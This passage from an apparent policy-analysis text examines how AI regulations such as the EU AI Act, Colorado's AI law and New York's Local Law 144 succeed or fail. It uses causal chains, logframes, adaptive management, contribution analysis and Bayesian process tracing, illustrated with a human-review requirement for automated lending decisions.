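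In the human review chain, the law passed, but the next two links, the standard and the authorities, weren't ready. Standards bodies and national governments were responsible for those delays, but the decision to postpone the rules was political. Businesses had asked for a later date, while campaign groups and citizens who answered the Commission's call for evidence disputed the need for one. The Commission had wanted the rules for hiring and credit to start six months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and no later than December 2027. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for a fixed date of December 2027, and the final law has one. The rules therefore can't start early even if the standards are ready early.

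Most of the Act survived. The bans on the worst practices and the rules for general-purpose models were already in force, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on time. Parliament and the national governments also refused to let firms skip registration for systems they themselves judge not to be high-risk. The law still includes the duty of human oversight, but it applies from a later date, which looks much like one of Bowen's retries.

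This retry has a lasting drawback, though. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 will fall under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. Cooley adds that the exemption covers further copies of the same type and model. A supplier that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not substantially change the design. The delay gives suppliers 16 more months to get systems onto the market this way.

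Multiplication also assumes that a link, once it holds, stays held. Here the missing standards sent the whole law back to the legislature, and other interests then had a chance to reopen other parts of it. Lawmakers softened firms' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, which had nothing to do with late standards. (They also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people, so reopening a law can work in either direction.)

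### Colorado's vanishing law

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in May 2024. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Firms had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and, where technically feasible, let people appeal against unfavourable decisions to a human reviewer. The Act was close to what the human review team wants.

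Polis signed it with open misgivings and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Technology companies lobbied against it. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their 2025 session, and in a special session that August they delayed the start to 30 June 2026. In December President Trump singled out the law for criticism in an executive order against state regulation of AI. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in May 2026.

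The vote was the link that failed, two years after it had apparently succeeded. Mostly the same people who had enacted the law, the governor and the legislature, undid it under pressure from companies and later from Washington. The narrower replacement drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments, but it keeps the duties to tell people about automated decisions that go against them and to give them a way to ask for human review. The review provision probably survived because it was easier for firms to accept than open-ended liability for discrimination.

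Pressman and Wildavsky noticed this danger in Oakland, where "Agreements had to be maintained after they were reached." Each year of preparation works like another clearance. If a law has a 90 percent chance of getting through each year intact, it has an 81 percent chance of getting through two. A short preparation period would avoid some of this risk, but the EU had two years and its standards still weren't ready. It might be better to start the law in stages, beginning with simple duties such as the appeal and leaving anything that needs a technical standard until later.

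These two laws are not a fair sample, because they attract attention for the trouble they ran into. Several parts of the EU's Act started on schedule. The two laws are therefore better evidence of where such chains break than of how often they break.

### Compliance on paper

A chain can also fail when every link appears to hold. The legislature enacts the duty, the committee publishes its standard, the inspector visits, and the lender can show that a named employee reviewed each contested file. But the employee spent nine seconds on each file and agreed with the AI every time. Anyone who records each link only as held or broken would count this chain as a success.

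The law sometimes gives firms another reason to do this. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted important decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender that has someone sign off on the computer's answer can argue that the restriction doesn't apply. Regulators have said that the person's involvement must be meaningful. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. That closed part of the loophole, but an applicant still has to find out how the lender used the score.

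This can happen even when reviewers aren't cynical. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Green worries that the policies then make things worse, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it.

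Persistence doesn't help when a link fails unnoticed, because nobody retries a link they believe is holding. Suppose six of the seven links get a second chance, but the remaining one, that reviewers can and do overrule the AI, has only a 30 percent chance of holding, and nobody would notice if it failed. The whole chain then has about a 28 percent chance of holding, while a team counting on retries would estimate 93 percent.

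It therefore seems better to ask how far a link holds than whether it holds. A supervisor could use the institute's test for auditors, with its planted errors and timings, and also record how often reviewers change the result. Zero reversals in ten thousand contested files would be suspicious. But firms given a target for reversals would just learn to reverse a few easy cases, and results on the planted errors are harder to fake.

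### Losing the ability to respond

The calculations so far use a fixed chance that each link holds. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, those chances fall while the chain is under way, because the process that causes the harm also weakens the people who would have to stop it.

Automated lending could weaken inspectors' ability to reason about the problem. Inspectors judge a lender's reviews partly from experience, and after ten years of it, few may ever have assessed a loan themselves. Their office may also rely on AI to summarise the evidence, perhaps using a model from the company that supplies the lender.

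People could also find it harder to act on what they know, since they have less leverage over banks and ministries that no longer depend on them. And they coordinate less well when they can't see that they share a problem. Rejected loan applicants used to meet the same loan officer and could compare what they were told, but each now gets a private message that may give a different reason.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. If the first of seven links has a 90 percent chance of holding and each later link's chance is five percentage points lower than the one before, the seventh has a 60 percent chance. The whole chain then has a 13 percent chance of holding, compared with 48 percent if every link had a 90 percent chance. Retries also become less valuable, because a second attempt comes later and has worse odds than the first.

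Nobody has measured such a decline, and AI could increase capacity for some time instead. An inspector with a good AI system could check every file at a lender instead of a sample of fifty. A small consumer group could analyse thousands of complaints, or draft a legal challenge that it could not have afforded before. For one country's lending rules over the next two or three years, the loss of capacity is probably small compared with ordinary obstacles such as late standards. It matters much more for plans that run for decades, which writers on gradual disempowerment tend to have in mind.

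If the decline is real, it is a reason to move some links earlier in the chain. The team could press for its official statistic on human review and a legal duty to keep records while people who remember how lending worked without AI can still say what the records should contain.

### Shortening and strengthening the chain

Some links in the chain may already be secured, so the team should find out what existing law allows before it asks for a new law. For example, the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive gives people a right to human intervention when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026, more than a year before the AI Act's rules on credit. Because the assessment only has to "involve" automated processing, a lender can't avoid the right just by having a person sign off.

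If a supervisor can use a power like this, the chain no longer needs the legislature's vote, and may not need new authorities to be appointed either. If both links drop out and each remaining link has a 90 percent chance of holding, the whole chain's chance rises from 48 percent with seven links to 59 percent with five. An old power may fit the new problem badly, a lender may challenge its use in court, and the credit directive does nothing for job applicants. But the team could start on credit at once and use what it learned to argue for a wider law.

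If a plan needs new consents, the team can try to reduce their number, for example by combining several measures into one bill. Three separate votes, each with an independent 90 percent chance of passing, will all pass about 73 percent of the time, so combining them makes sense only if the single bill has a better chance than that. Its chance may be lower, because a bigger bill unites people who each dislike a different part of it.

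Another method is for the law to include a short default standard for human review, which would apply until the standards committee finished a better one. Firms with seats on the committee would then gain nothing from a delay. Legislators would have to accept a cruder rule at first, and some lenders would complain with good reason.

The team can also pursue more than one route. If two independent chains each have a 48 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 73 percent, and with three chains it is 86 percent. But it is as easy to be too optimistic about multiple routes as it is to be too pessimistic about multiple stages. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that someone who lists many routes, slightly overestimates each and adds up the chances can make almost anything seem likely. Adding the chances for the three chains gives an impossible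 144 percent, because futures in which several chains succeed are counted more than once.

Routes also tend to share links. The team might press for a law while also helping an applicant bring a test case, and a court ruling could replace the vote, the standard and the inspectors. Both routes would still need the original finding, a firm that complies, a reviewer who can overrule the AI, and applicants who ask for a review. If every link has a 90 percent chance of holding, including each of the three steps in court, the second route raises the chance of success from 48 percent to 61 percent. Two routes with no shared links would raise it to 73 percent. Adding more routes of this kind could never raise it above 66 percent, the chance that all four shared links hold. After the second route, the team would probably do more good by finding out what makes reviewers willing to disagree with the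 AI.

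## Choosing between a fixed plan and step-by-step adaptation

The human review team doesn't yet know what makes a reviewer willing to disagree with the AI. A foundation will still want to see a plan before it funds the work, and many funders want a logframe, a table that fixes a project's activities, results and targets in advance. Problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA) is an alternative for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. A team using it starts from a local problem and works out the plan through short rounds of trial and revision.

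### The logframe

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) adopted the logframe around 1970, after consultants told the agency that its project plans were vague, that it was unclear who was responsible for results, and that evaluators and managers couldn't agree on what a project was for. In the logframe, as described in USAID's *Logical Framework Modifications Based on Experience*, planners define a project's inputs, outputs, purpose and goal in measurable terms, state how each should lead to the next, and list the outside conditions these links depend on.

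A logical framework usually has four rows. From the bottom up, they are the activities, their outputs, the purpose (the change the project should bring about) and the goal (the wider improvement it should contribute to). The four columns hold a description, an indicator, the source of the evidence and the assumptions. According to INTRAC's *The logical framework* (2024), planners normally fill in the first column from the top down, then the assumptions from the bottom up, and the two middle columns last. A reader can then check the logic from the bottom row up. If the team does the activities and the assumptions hold, it should get the outputs, and the same reasoning links each row to the one above.

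Here is the purpose row for the institute's work on lending, with invented figures.

| Purpose | Indicator | Means of verification | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders have a person properly review the rejections that applicants contest | By the end of 2028, reviewers at the ten largest lenders spend at least ten minutes on 80 percent of contested files | The supervisor's yearly inspection of lenders' time records | Reviewers may overrule the AI, and applicants know they can ask for a review |

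Funders like logframes because they are short and look alike, so an official supervising fifty grants can quickly see which ones are behind. Britain's aid department, DFID, required one from every research programme and used it as the main tool for monitoring progress. Its *Logframe Guidance for Research Programmes* advised authors to write simply, since the team might have changed by the time anyone reviewed the table.

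### Early guesses and easy targets

The ten-minute target in the institute's logframe is a guess. Suppose the institute's experiment with planted errors shows that extra time hardly helps, and that reviewers catch most mistakes when applicants can add evidence to the file. The institute would then have to ask its funder to replace the target, and staff who worry about looking unsuccessful may prefer to keep it.

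The lenders could also meet the target with token reviews, by leaving each file open for ten minutes. The institute would then report success even though applicants would be no better off.

INTRAC's *Programmatic results frameworks* (2024) adds two criticisms of logframes. If a logframe allows only one purpose, planners squeeze a series of changes into a single sentence. Planners also write the logframe from one organisation's point of view, so outputs and outcomes become confused when several organisations are involved.

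In *Building State Capability*, the development researchers Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) object mainly to the rigidity of fixed plans. When reformers run into hostile politics or a shortage of skilled staff, a plan that fixes each step in advance makes it very hard to adjust, and the reform often stalls.

Funders are more to blame for some of this than the logframe itself. WEDC's *The Logical Framework* accepts that a logframe may have to change often where conditions change fast, and USAID described eight modifications to its own version after two years of use. Planners can also use the assumptions column to admit what they don't know. But a target is hard to change once it is in a contract, even if it was provisional when written.

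### Copying the form without the function

Andrews and colleagues think many reforms fail because governments copy the laws and offices of successful countries without acquiring the ability to do what those offices do. They call this isomorphic mimicry. For example, in 2012 a watchdog gave Uganda 99 out of 100 for the quality of its anti-corruption laws, yet newspapers reported that Britain was suspending a large project there because of a corruption scandal.

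They also cite an experiment in which researchers sent ten deliberately misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries, all of which had the same official policy of returning such letters within 30 days. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned every letter within 90 days, while 25 countries returned none in that time. So the same policy can produce very different results. The experiment doesn't show that copying causes failure, since a post office may lack money or staff.

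Their comparison of anti-corruption agencies is more relevant. Hong Kong created its commission in the 1970s in response to a police corruption crisis, and its leaders needed the commission to succeed. Malawi conceived a similar bureau in 1994, when donors were pushing for one. The bureau has achieved few prosecutions, and politicians haven't given it the independence it needs.

Andrews and colleagues also rated the ability of 102 developing countries to carry out their own policies. They classed 49 as weak or very weak, and in 36 of those, this ability had declined in recent decades. Part of the decline may not be real, because one of the three indexes they used measures countries only relative to each other, so a country's score can fall without its ability getting worse. But the low ratings are a good reason not to assume a new law will change much.

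A government could copy human review in the same way, by making the review a legal duty, naming an authority and publishing a standard without employing any inspectors who know how to assess a loan.

### How PDIA works

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation*, set out four principles and contrast each with standard practice:

1. Local people choose the problem, instead of importing a "best practice" from elsewhere.
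2. Managers encourage experiments, instead of requiring staff to carry out a policy exactly as designed.
3. The team learns quickly from feedback, instead of waiting for an evaluation after the project.
4. Many people help to find a solution they can support and use, instead of relying on outside experts.

It is easy to choose the wrong problem. In their book, Andrews and colleagues warn against defining a problem as the lack of a solution one already prefers. "Lenders don't have human reviewers" defines the problem this way. "People are refused loans because of mistakes that nobody corrects" is better because it leaves open whether more reviewers are the answer.

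The team then breaks the problem into causes by repeatedly asking why, a technique from Toyota's factories. The mistake stayed in the file because nobody read it. Nobody read it because the reviewer had four hundred files that day, and the reviewer had that many because the lender had cut its staff to match its rivals' costs. A second line of questions might reveal that the applicant never asked for a review because the rejection letter didn't mention one. The two causes need different remedies, and rewriting a letter is much cheaper than hiring people.

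The answers can surprise the people who ask. In a country the book calls Mantia, officials wanted more jobs in one industry and assumed that business regulations were the obstacle. When they asked firms, the firms named more than forty problems, few of which concerned those regulations.

For each cause, the team checks whether it has enough authority (permission and support from those in charge), acceptance (agreement from the people affected) and ability (time, money and skills) to act. The supervisor could probably get lenders to change their letters this year. Making them hire reviewers would meet far more resistance, so the team might begin there by collecting cases that show the harm the mistakes cause. Andrews and colleagues recommend acting boldly on causes where all three are present and building up whatever is missing on the others.

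Each round begins with a small step and a date. Afterwards the team discusses what it achieved, what it learned and what to do next, and reports to the person who authorised the work. In another disguised country, Nostria, a five-year project to build an electronic case management system for the courts had failed. A new team started by asking its members to find out what data their offices already had and report back the next afternoon. The offices had more than the members had thought, but their superiors wouldn't let them share it. Once they had permission, half of them couldn't use Excel, so their colleagues taught them. After seven months they had a spreadsheet that showed where the courts needed judges.

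Funders may find this too open-ended, so Andrews and colleagues designed the Searchframe to replace the logframe. It specifies what the solved problem would look like, some intermediate aims, and the dates on which the team will report. It gives detailed steps only for the first round. After each round, the team tells the funder which assumptions were wrong and what it has changed.

### Results in six African countries

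The most systematic test of PDIA so far is a programme for African finance ministries run by CABRI, an intergovernmental organisation. In 2018, six teams of six officials, one team per country, each spent eight months on a budget problem. The Central African Republic's team asked why ministries were failing to spend the money the state had set aside for investment.

Lawson, Hegarty and colleagues (2020) report in *Interim Evaluation of the CABRI Building PFM Capabilities programme* that the team brought weaker ministries together with better ones, agreed a procedure for communication between ministries and the procurement office, and issued guidelines and provided training on feasibility studies. Feasibility studies also got their own budget line. Between 2017 and 2019, the health ministry went from spending 1 percent of its domestically funded investment budget to spending 56 percent, and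 the education ministry went from 17 percent to 40 percent.

These are large changes in a country with some of the worst conditions for reform. But the evaluators had no comparison group, so some of the rise might have happened anyway, and spending a budget doesn't guarantee good clinics.

Lesotho and Liberia made modest progress, and Liberia's may have been partly due to pressure from the International Monetary Fund. Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Nigeria made no clear progress. In Ghana, the team wanted to stop ministries overspending but found that senior politicians had approved much of it. Lawson and colleagues found that the successful teams had the support of a concerned and influential person, a well-defined problem, and enough time to work on it.

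They call three out of six an impressive success rate, because earlier evidence put the failure rate of traditional projects at 40 to 70 percent. But three failures out of six is 50 percent, within that range. Their better argument is that traditional projects rarely try to achieve anything in eight months. In *Is the problem driven iterative adaptation approach (PDIA) a panacea*, a later article on the same programme, Lawson and Harris (2023) don't claim to measure the programme's causal effect. They largely agree with an earlier critic, Allen, that a technical method may achieve little when the problem is political.

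Andrews had previously examined 30 public sector reforms and found that they relied more on problems and experiments than on ready-made solutions and fixed plans. But all 30 came from a collection of successes, so the study can't show whether failed reforms used the same methods. All 30 also combined the two approaches to some extent.

The evidence for related methods has similar weaknesses. *What does the evidence tell us about ‘thinking and working politically’* (Green, 2019) discusses a review of 44 case studies of politically informed aid, which found that much of the evidence was anecdotal and came from successes that insiders chose to report. *Tom Aston continues yesterday’s summary of what we know about adaptive management* responds to such doubts by citing longer studies that found effects over several years, including one of a decade of work in Vanuatu. It seems that adaptation can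 work in difficult places, but that nobody has shown it works more often than a good fixed plan.

### When to adapt and when to commit

Andrews and colleagues explain the choice with two journeys. Anyone with a road map could plan a drive from St Louis to Los Angeles in 2015. In 1804, an expedition from St Louis to the Pacific had to find a route, turn back when a river blocked the way, and draw the map as it went.

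Most AI risks that are still taking shape call for some steps that can be planned in advance and others that can't. The team knows how to set up a register of complaints about loans, but it doesn't know how reviewers will behave when the AI writes a persuasive defence of each decision, or whether AI systems will soon be handling the appeals too. A detailed plan for 2029 would have to rely on guesses about both.

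Adapting requires feedback that arrives in time to be useful. For example, five lenders could try a new rejection letter, and within a month the supervisor would know whether more applicants asked for a review. If the letter confused people, the supervisor could, without consulting anyone, tell the lenders to go back to the old one. In this case, spending a year designing the perfect letter would be wasteful.

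Gradual disempowerment is much harder to handle this way, because clear feedback might take decades and arrive too late to act on. A team can still experiment with small remedies, but it can't treat the whole process as a trial. Large adaptive programmes also need a lot of resources and analysis, and funders should allow for this from the start, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Learnings from setting up large scale adaptive management programs* (2025).

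A fixed commitment is better where delay would make the harm hard to undo. Once a lender has dismissed its experienced reviewers, a rule change next year won't bring them back. Commitments also help organizations that have to invest before they see results. A lender won't want to train two hundred reviewers if the duty might disappear in 18 months, and its rivals will hesitate for the same reason.

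Revising a plan also gives its opponents another chance to weaken it. After the EU postponed its high-risk rules and Colorado replaced its AI law, companies have good reason to think that lobbying works after a law passes but before it takes effect. The problem is worst in a collective action trap, because a promise of restraint is most useful when it becomes hard to keep, which is also when the firm that made it will find the best arguments for revising it.

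On the other hand, a bad rule that nobody can change may do harm for years. If legislators had written the ten minutes into law, changing it would require another vote. They could avoid this by writing only the duty to provide a proper review into law, and letting the standards committee decide what a proper review involves.

### How AI rules and company frameworks allow for revision

The EU's AI Act already makes some changes easier than others. The European Commission must regularly check whether the Act's list of high-risk uses needs updating. It can add a use without a new law, although Parliament and the national governments can object. It can remove one only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. Adding a use is therefore easier than removing one, though legislators can still change the Act itself.

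California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year. They may still weaken a framework, but they must publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how revision can work in both directions. The company has published it since 2023 and describes its approach as "proportional, iterative, and exportable" (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0 came out in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

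When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of use had taught it a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to be more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports, and outside reviewers for those reports. This looks like learning, at least on paper, since a company has an obvious reason to assess its own products generously.

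The same version dropped the policy's best-known promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required. If Anthropic's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would temporarily stop training more powerful ones. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording and reports its removal. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons.

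Both reasons concern what Anthropic would lose by keeping its promise, not new findings about how dangerous the models are or which safeguards work. That is a fairly good sign that a revision is a weakening. Anthropic may have been in a collective action trap, but it could have made the promise conditional on its rivals' actions from the start. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalled employees saying that they would revise the policy as they learned, but never saying that it depended on other companies adopting something similar.

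Anthropic also lost some trust over the change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and asked, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic still paused some training that summer, but outsiders could no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

### Which links to fix

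For each link in its causal chain, a team can commit to a fixed plan if delay would make the harm hard to undo, if other people have to invest or give something up in reliance on the plan, or if the people who would gain from weakening it would strongly influence any revision. The team can leave the link open if it will learn within months whether a step worked, can easily undo the step, and can name the person who would change course.

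Many links meet both tests. For these, the team should fix the result and the date but leave the method open. The division might look like this for the seven links in the human review chain, applied to lending.

| Link | Fix | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish the finding | A yearly figure, always measured the same way | Which experiment to run next |
| Legislature adopts the duty | The duty, its start date, and that it binds every lender | Which other decisions to add later |
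| Standards body defines review | A deadline, with a simple default until then | Time per file and the test for reviewers |
| Authorities enforce it | Several years' funding and the power to fine | Which lenders to inspect, and how |
| Firms comply | Records of every contested case | How each lender organises the work |
| Reviewers can overrule the AI | Their right to do so without a penalty | Training, and how to present the AI's advice |
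| Applicants use the review | The right to be told about it and to add evidence | The wording of the letter |

The open items need rules for changing them, or they will drift toward the cheapest option. The supervisor could review the time per file once a year, using the latest results on planted errors, and publish its reasons for any change. If the committee couldn't agree on a new figure, the old one would stay. Lenders could still argue that ten minutes is too long, but they would have to show that reviewers catch as many mistakes in five.

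## Finding out whether an intervention made a difference

Suppose the supervisor's guidance on human review has been in force for two years, and lenders' reviewers now catch 60 percent of planted errors, up from 30 percent. The institute would like to tell its funder that its research helped, but the reviewers might have improved just as much without the institute. In those two years, a newspaper also exposed a careless lender, an EU directive gave borrowers new rights, and several lenders bought software that highlights doubtful entries in a file.

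### Why experiments are seldom possible

A rule for a whole market is much harder to test in a randomized trial than a drug is. If the supervisor exempted five of ten lenders at random, the exempt lenders would gain at the others' expense, so the result wouldn't show what happens when the rule applies to all ten. A fair test would have to assign the rule at random to whole countries, and governments don't let researchers choose their laws that way.

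A country also has only one economy, in which many things change at once, so nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. The delay makes this worse, because if a remedy for gradual disempowerment takes twenty years to work, hundreds of other laws and several generations of AI will have affected the result.

Smaller experiments are still possible. A lender could randomly send rejected applicants one of two versions of its letter and count how many ask for a review after each. If countries adopt a rule at different times, economists can compare early adopters with late ones, though early adopters usually differ in other ways. But no experiment can test a link such as the legislature's vote, because the vote happens only once.

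### Contribution analysis

Theory-based evaluation, the approach Weiss proposed for neighbourhood programmes, checks each link of the theory of change against evidence, so it doesn't need a comparison group. One widely used version is contribution analysis, which leads to a contribution claim, a reasoned claim that an intervention was one of the causes of a result. John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's Auditor General, summarised the method in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a short guide for managers of agricultural research. Here are his six steps, applied to the institute.

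1. Set out the question. The institute can't say what percentage of the improvement it caused, but it can ask whether it is reasonable to conclude that its experiment made a difference. It should also decide how sure it needs to be, and whether five people could plausibly have had such an effect.
2. Write the theory of change, including the risks to each link and the other things that might produce the same result.
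3. Gather the evidence that already exists on the results, the assumptions and the other influences.
4. Assemble the story and look for weak links. The institute might have good inspection figures, but only a friendly official's word that the experiment influenced the guidance.
5. Collect new evidence on the weak links, for instance by requesting earlier drafts of the guidance.
6. Revise the story, and return to step four if it is still weak.

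Mayne gives four conditions for a credible claim. The theory must be plausible and accepted by at least some of the main people involved. The programme must have carried out its activities. Evidence must show that the expected chain of results occurred. The evaluator must have assessed other influences and either ruled them out or acknowledged what they contributed. TASO's *Contribution Analysis* calls the first two conditions plausibility and fidelity.

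A programme can meet the first three conditions without having made any difference. A lender might retrain its reviewers a month after the guidance appeared because it had booked the course a year earlier. The fourth condition therefore matters a lot. In a later article, however, Mayne argues that outside factors play only a limited role in reaching a contribution claim, and that the claim should rest on a causal narrative. This seems right if the narrative shows in enough detail how each step produced the next, rather than just listing events in order. For example, it might cite minutes in which the lender's managers discuss the guidance and then order the course. Mayne also argues that the opinions of the people involved shouldn't be central to the claim, which is a good reason not to rely on the friendly official.

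How much of the chain to check depends on what people already know. Mayne thinks an evaluation of a vaccination programme may only need to confirm that staff gave the vaccinations, because earlier programmes have shown that vaccinated people become immune. Nobody has comparable evidence that a published standard leads to better decisions on loans, so the institute would have to check the chain at least as far as the reviewers. Readers can't tell from the label "contribution analysis" how far an evaluation went, so they should check. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* notes that use of the method has become more varied, which has caused uncertainty about what kinds of claim it supports.

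### Weighing a piece of evidence

Process tracing is a way of judging how much a piece of evidence should change an evaluator's mind. The evaluator asks what evidence each explanation would predict in this particular case, and then looks for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the main tests in the 1990s. A claim has to pass a hoop test to remain believable, but passing does little to confirm it. Finding a smoking gun strongly supports a claim, but not finding one weakens it only slightly, because most true claims leave no such evidence.

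Suppose the institute claims that its experiment was one reason the guidance lets applicants add evidence to their files. Whether the official who wrote that clause had already seen the results is a hoop test, because if not, the claim is almost certainly false. A memo in which the official gives the experiment as the reason would be a smoking gun.

Many pieces of evidence fall between the two. Suppose the clause is missing from every draft before the official met the institute's researchers and appears in the next one. Before seeing the drafts, the evaluator gives the claim a probability of 0.3. The evaluator also thinks there is a 60 percent chance of finding this pattern if the claim is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false, so the pattern is six times likelier if the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

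0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

In 100 similar cases, the claim would be true in 30, and 18 of those would show the pattern. It would be false in the other 70, and 7 of those would show the pattern too. So the claim would be true in 18 of the 25 cases that show the pattern, or 72 percent.

The table does the same calculation for all three pieces of evidence, each time starting from 30 percent. All the figures are invented.

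| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official had the results before writing the clause (hoop test) | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| The clause first appears after the meeting | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| A memo gives the experiment as the reason (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

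The result depends heavily on the starting figure. After seeing the drafts, a sceptic who started at 10 percent would be at 40 percent, and an enthusiast who started at 50 percent would be at 86 percent. An evaluator should therefore publish the starting figure and show the result for a few others.

An evaluator can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the official says in an interview that the clause came after the meeting, this adds almost nothing to what the drafts already show. An evaluator who treated the interview as new evidence, again six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would wrongly raise the probability from 72 to 94 percent.

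### Support factors and derailers

These tests help an evaluator decide whether a link held, but they don't explain why a link failed. *Making predictions of programme success more reliable* (Cartwright, Charlton and colleagues, 2020) proposes a "causal-process-tracing theory of change". Despite the similar name, this is a more detailed way of writing out the chain, which planners can use beforehand and evaluators afterwards.

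They begin with an overall theory of why the programme should work and a description of the settings in which it can. For each step, they then add a principle that explains why one event tends to produce the next. They also list support factors, which are conditions that have to be in place for this to happen, derailers, which could stop or weaken it, and safeguards against the derailers. Cartwright and colleagues mention programmes that paid parents to take their children to clinics that didn't exist. The principle that parents respond to money may well have been sound, but an obvious support factor was missing.

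One of their main examples is a programme that gives community health workers a phone app to record children's growth, so that distant officials get accurate figures in time to help underweight children. One step relies on the principle that automated methods encourage people to submit data, and it also needs health workers who are able to send the data. Other duties or faulty technology could derail this step, so the safeguards include checking that the technology works and that workers aren't under too much other pressure. The programme won't help as much as expected where health workers already calculate children's nutritional status well by hand.

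For the last link in the human review chain, the principle might be that people tend to challenge a decision they think is mistaken if doing so is easy. The support factors are that they know they can ask for a review and have evidence to add. A derailer would be a lender that hides the request form four menus deep in its app, and a safeguard would be a standard form that the supervisor requires. If hardly anyone asked for a review, the evaluator could check whether applicants didn't care or couldn't find the form.

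The principles describe only what a cause tends to do, since other causes may counteract it. This is realistic, but it lets the evaluator blame almost any failure on a derailer that somebody thought of later. The institute can guard against this by listing the derailers in advance and saying how it would recognise each one. If a link then fails and none of the listed derailers has occurred, the principle itself is probably wrong.

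### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for people to evaluate it. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless the tool had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received notice. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

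An audit compares how often people in different groups advance. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's rate is 0.8 times the men's. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law requires employers to publish such ratios but doesn't set a minimum. It therefore relies on employers commissioning audits, the city catching those that don't, and bad publicity or fear of lawsuits making employers and software suppliers fix unfair tools.

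For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the published audits and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98 percent of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18.

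These figures are only moderate evidence that employers broke the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. An employer that published nothing might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have concluded that its recruiters have enough say that the law doesn't cover the tool. In all three cases, an evaluator would expect to find few audits, and applicants get no audit to read. In Cartwright and colleagues' terms, the employers' discretion is a derailer.

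Published audits can be misleading too. Gerchick and colleagues found that many lacked demographic data on some applicants, and that tools which seemed acceptable could often have fallen below 0.8 if those applicants had been counted. Suppose the example above had another 20 applicants who didn't state their sex, all of them women whom the tool rejected. The women's rate would then be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

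The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on an IT company's blog, reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, and that the city had received only two complaints in two years.

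Two complaints could mean that employers were obeying the law or that applicants didn't know how to complain. The state's auditors made 12 test calls to the city, and only three reached the right place. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants are also often unaware that AI tools have screened them. This evidence makes the second explanation much more likely.

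There is therefore fairly good evidence that enforcement was weak between July 2023 and June 2025, the period the state audited. There is much less evidence on whether the law made hiring fairer. The table shows what an evaluator could look for.

| | Would count for the law | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A supplier's change log that links a new scoring method to a poor audit result | A lawyer's memo on how to describe a tool so that the law doesn't apply |
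| Interviews | Hiring managers who can say which tool they dropped after an audit, and when | Suppliers who say that no customer has ever asked about an audit result |
| Behaviour | Ratios improve at employers the law covers, and less elsewhere | Ratios improve just as much in cities without such a law |

The last piece of evidence would need care. Suppliers sell the same software across the country, so if the law made one of them fix its product, applicants in Chicago would benefit as well. The evaluator would then need the change log to tell whether the law had worked everywhere or nowhere. Fear of other lawsuits is a serious rival explanation, since a federal agency had already sued a tutoring company that it accused of using software to reject older applicants. (The company settled.)

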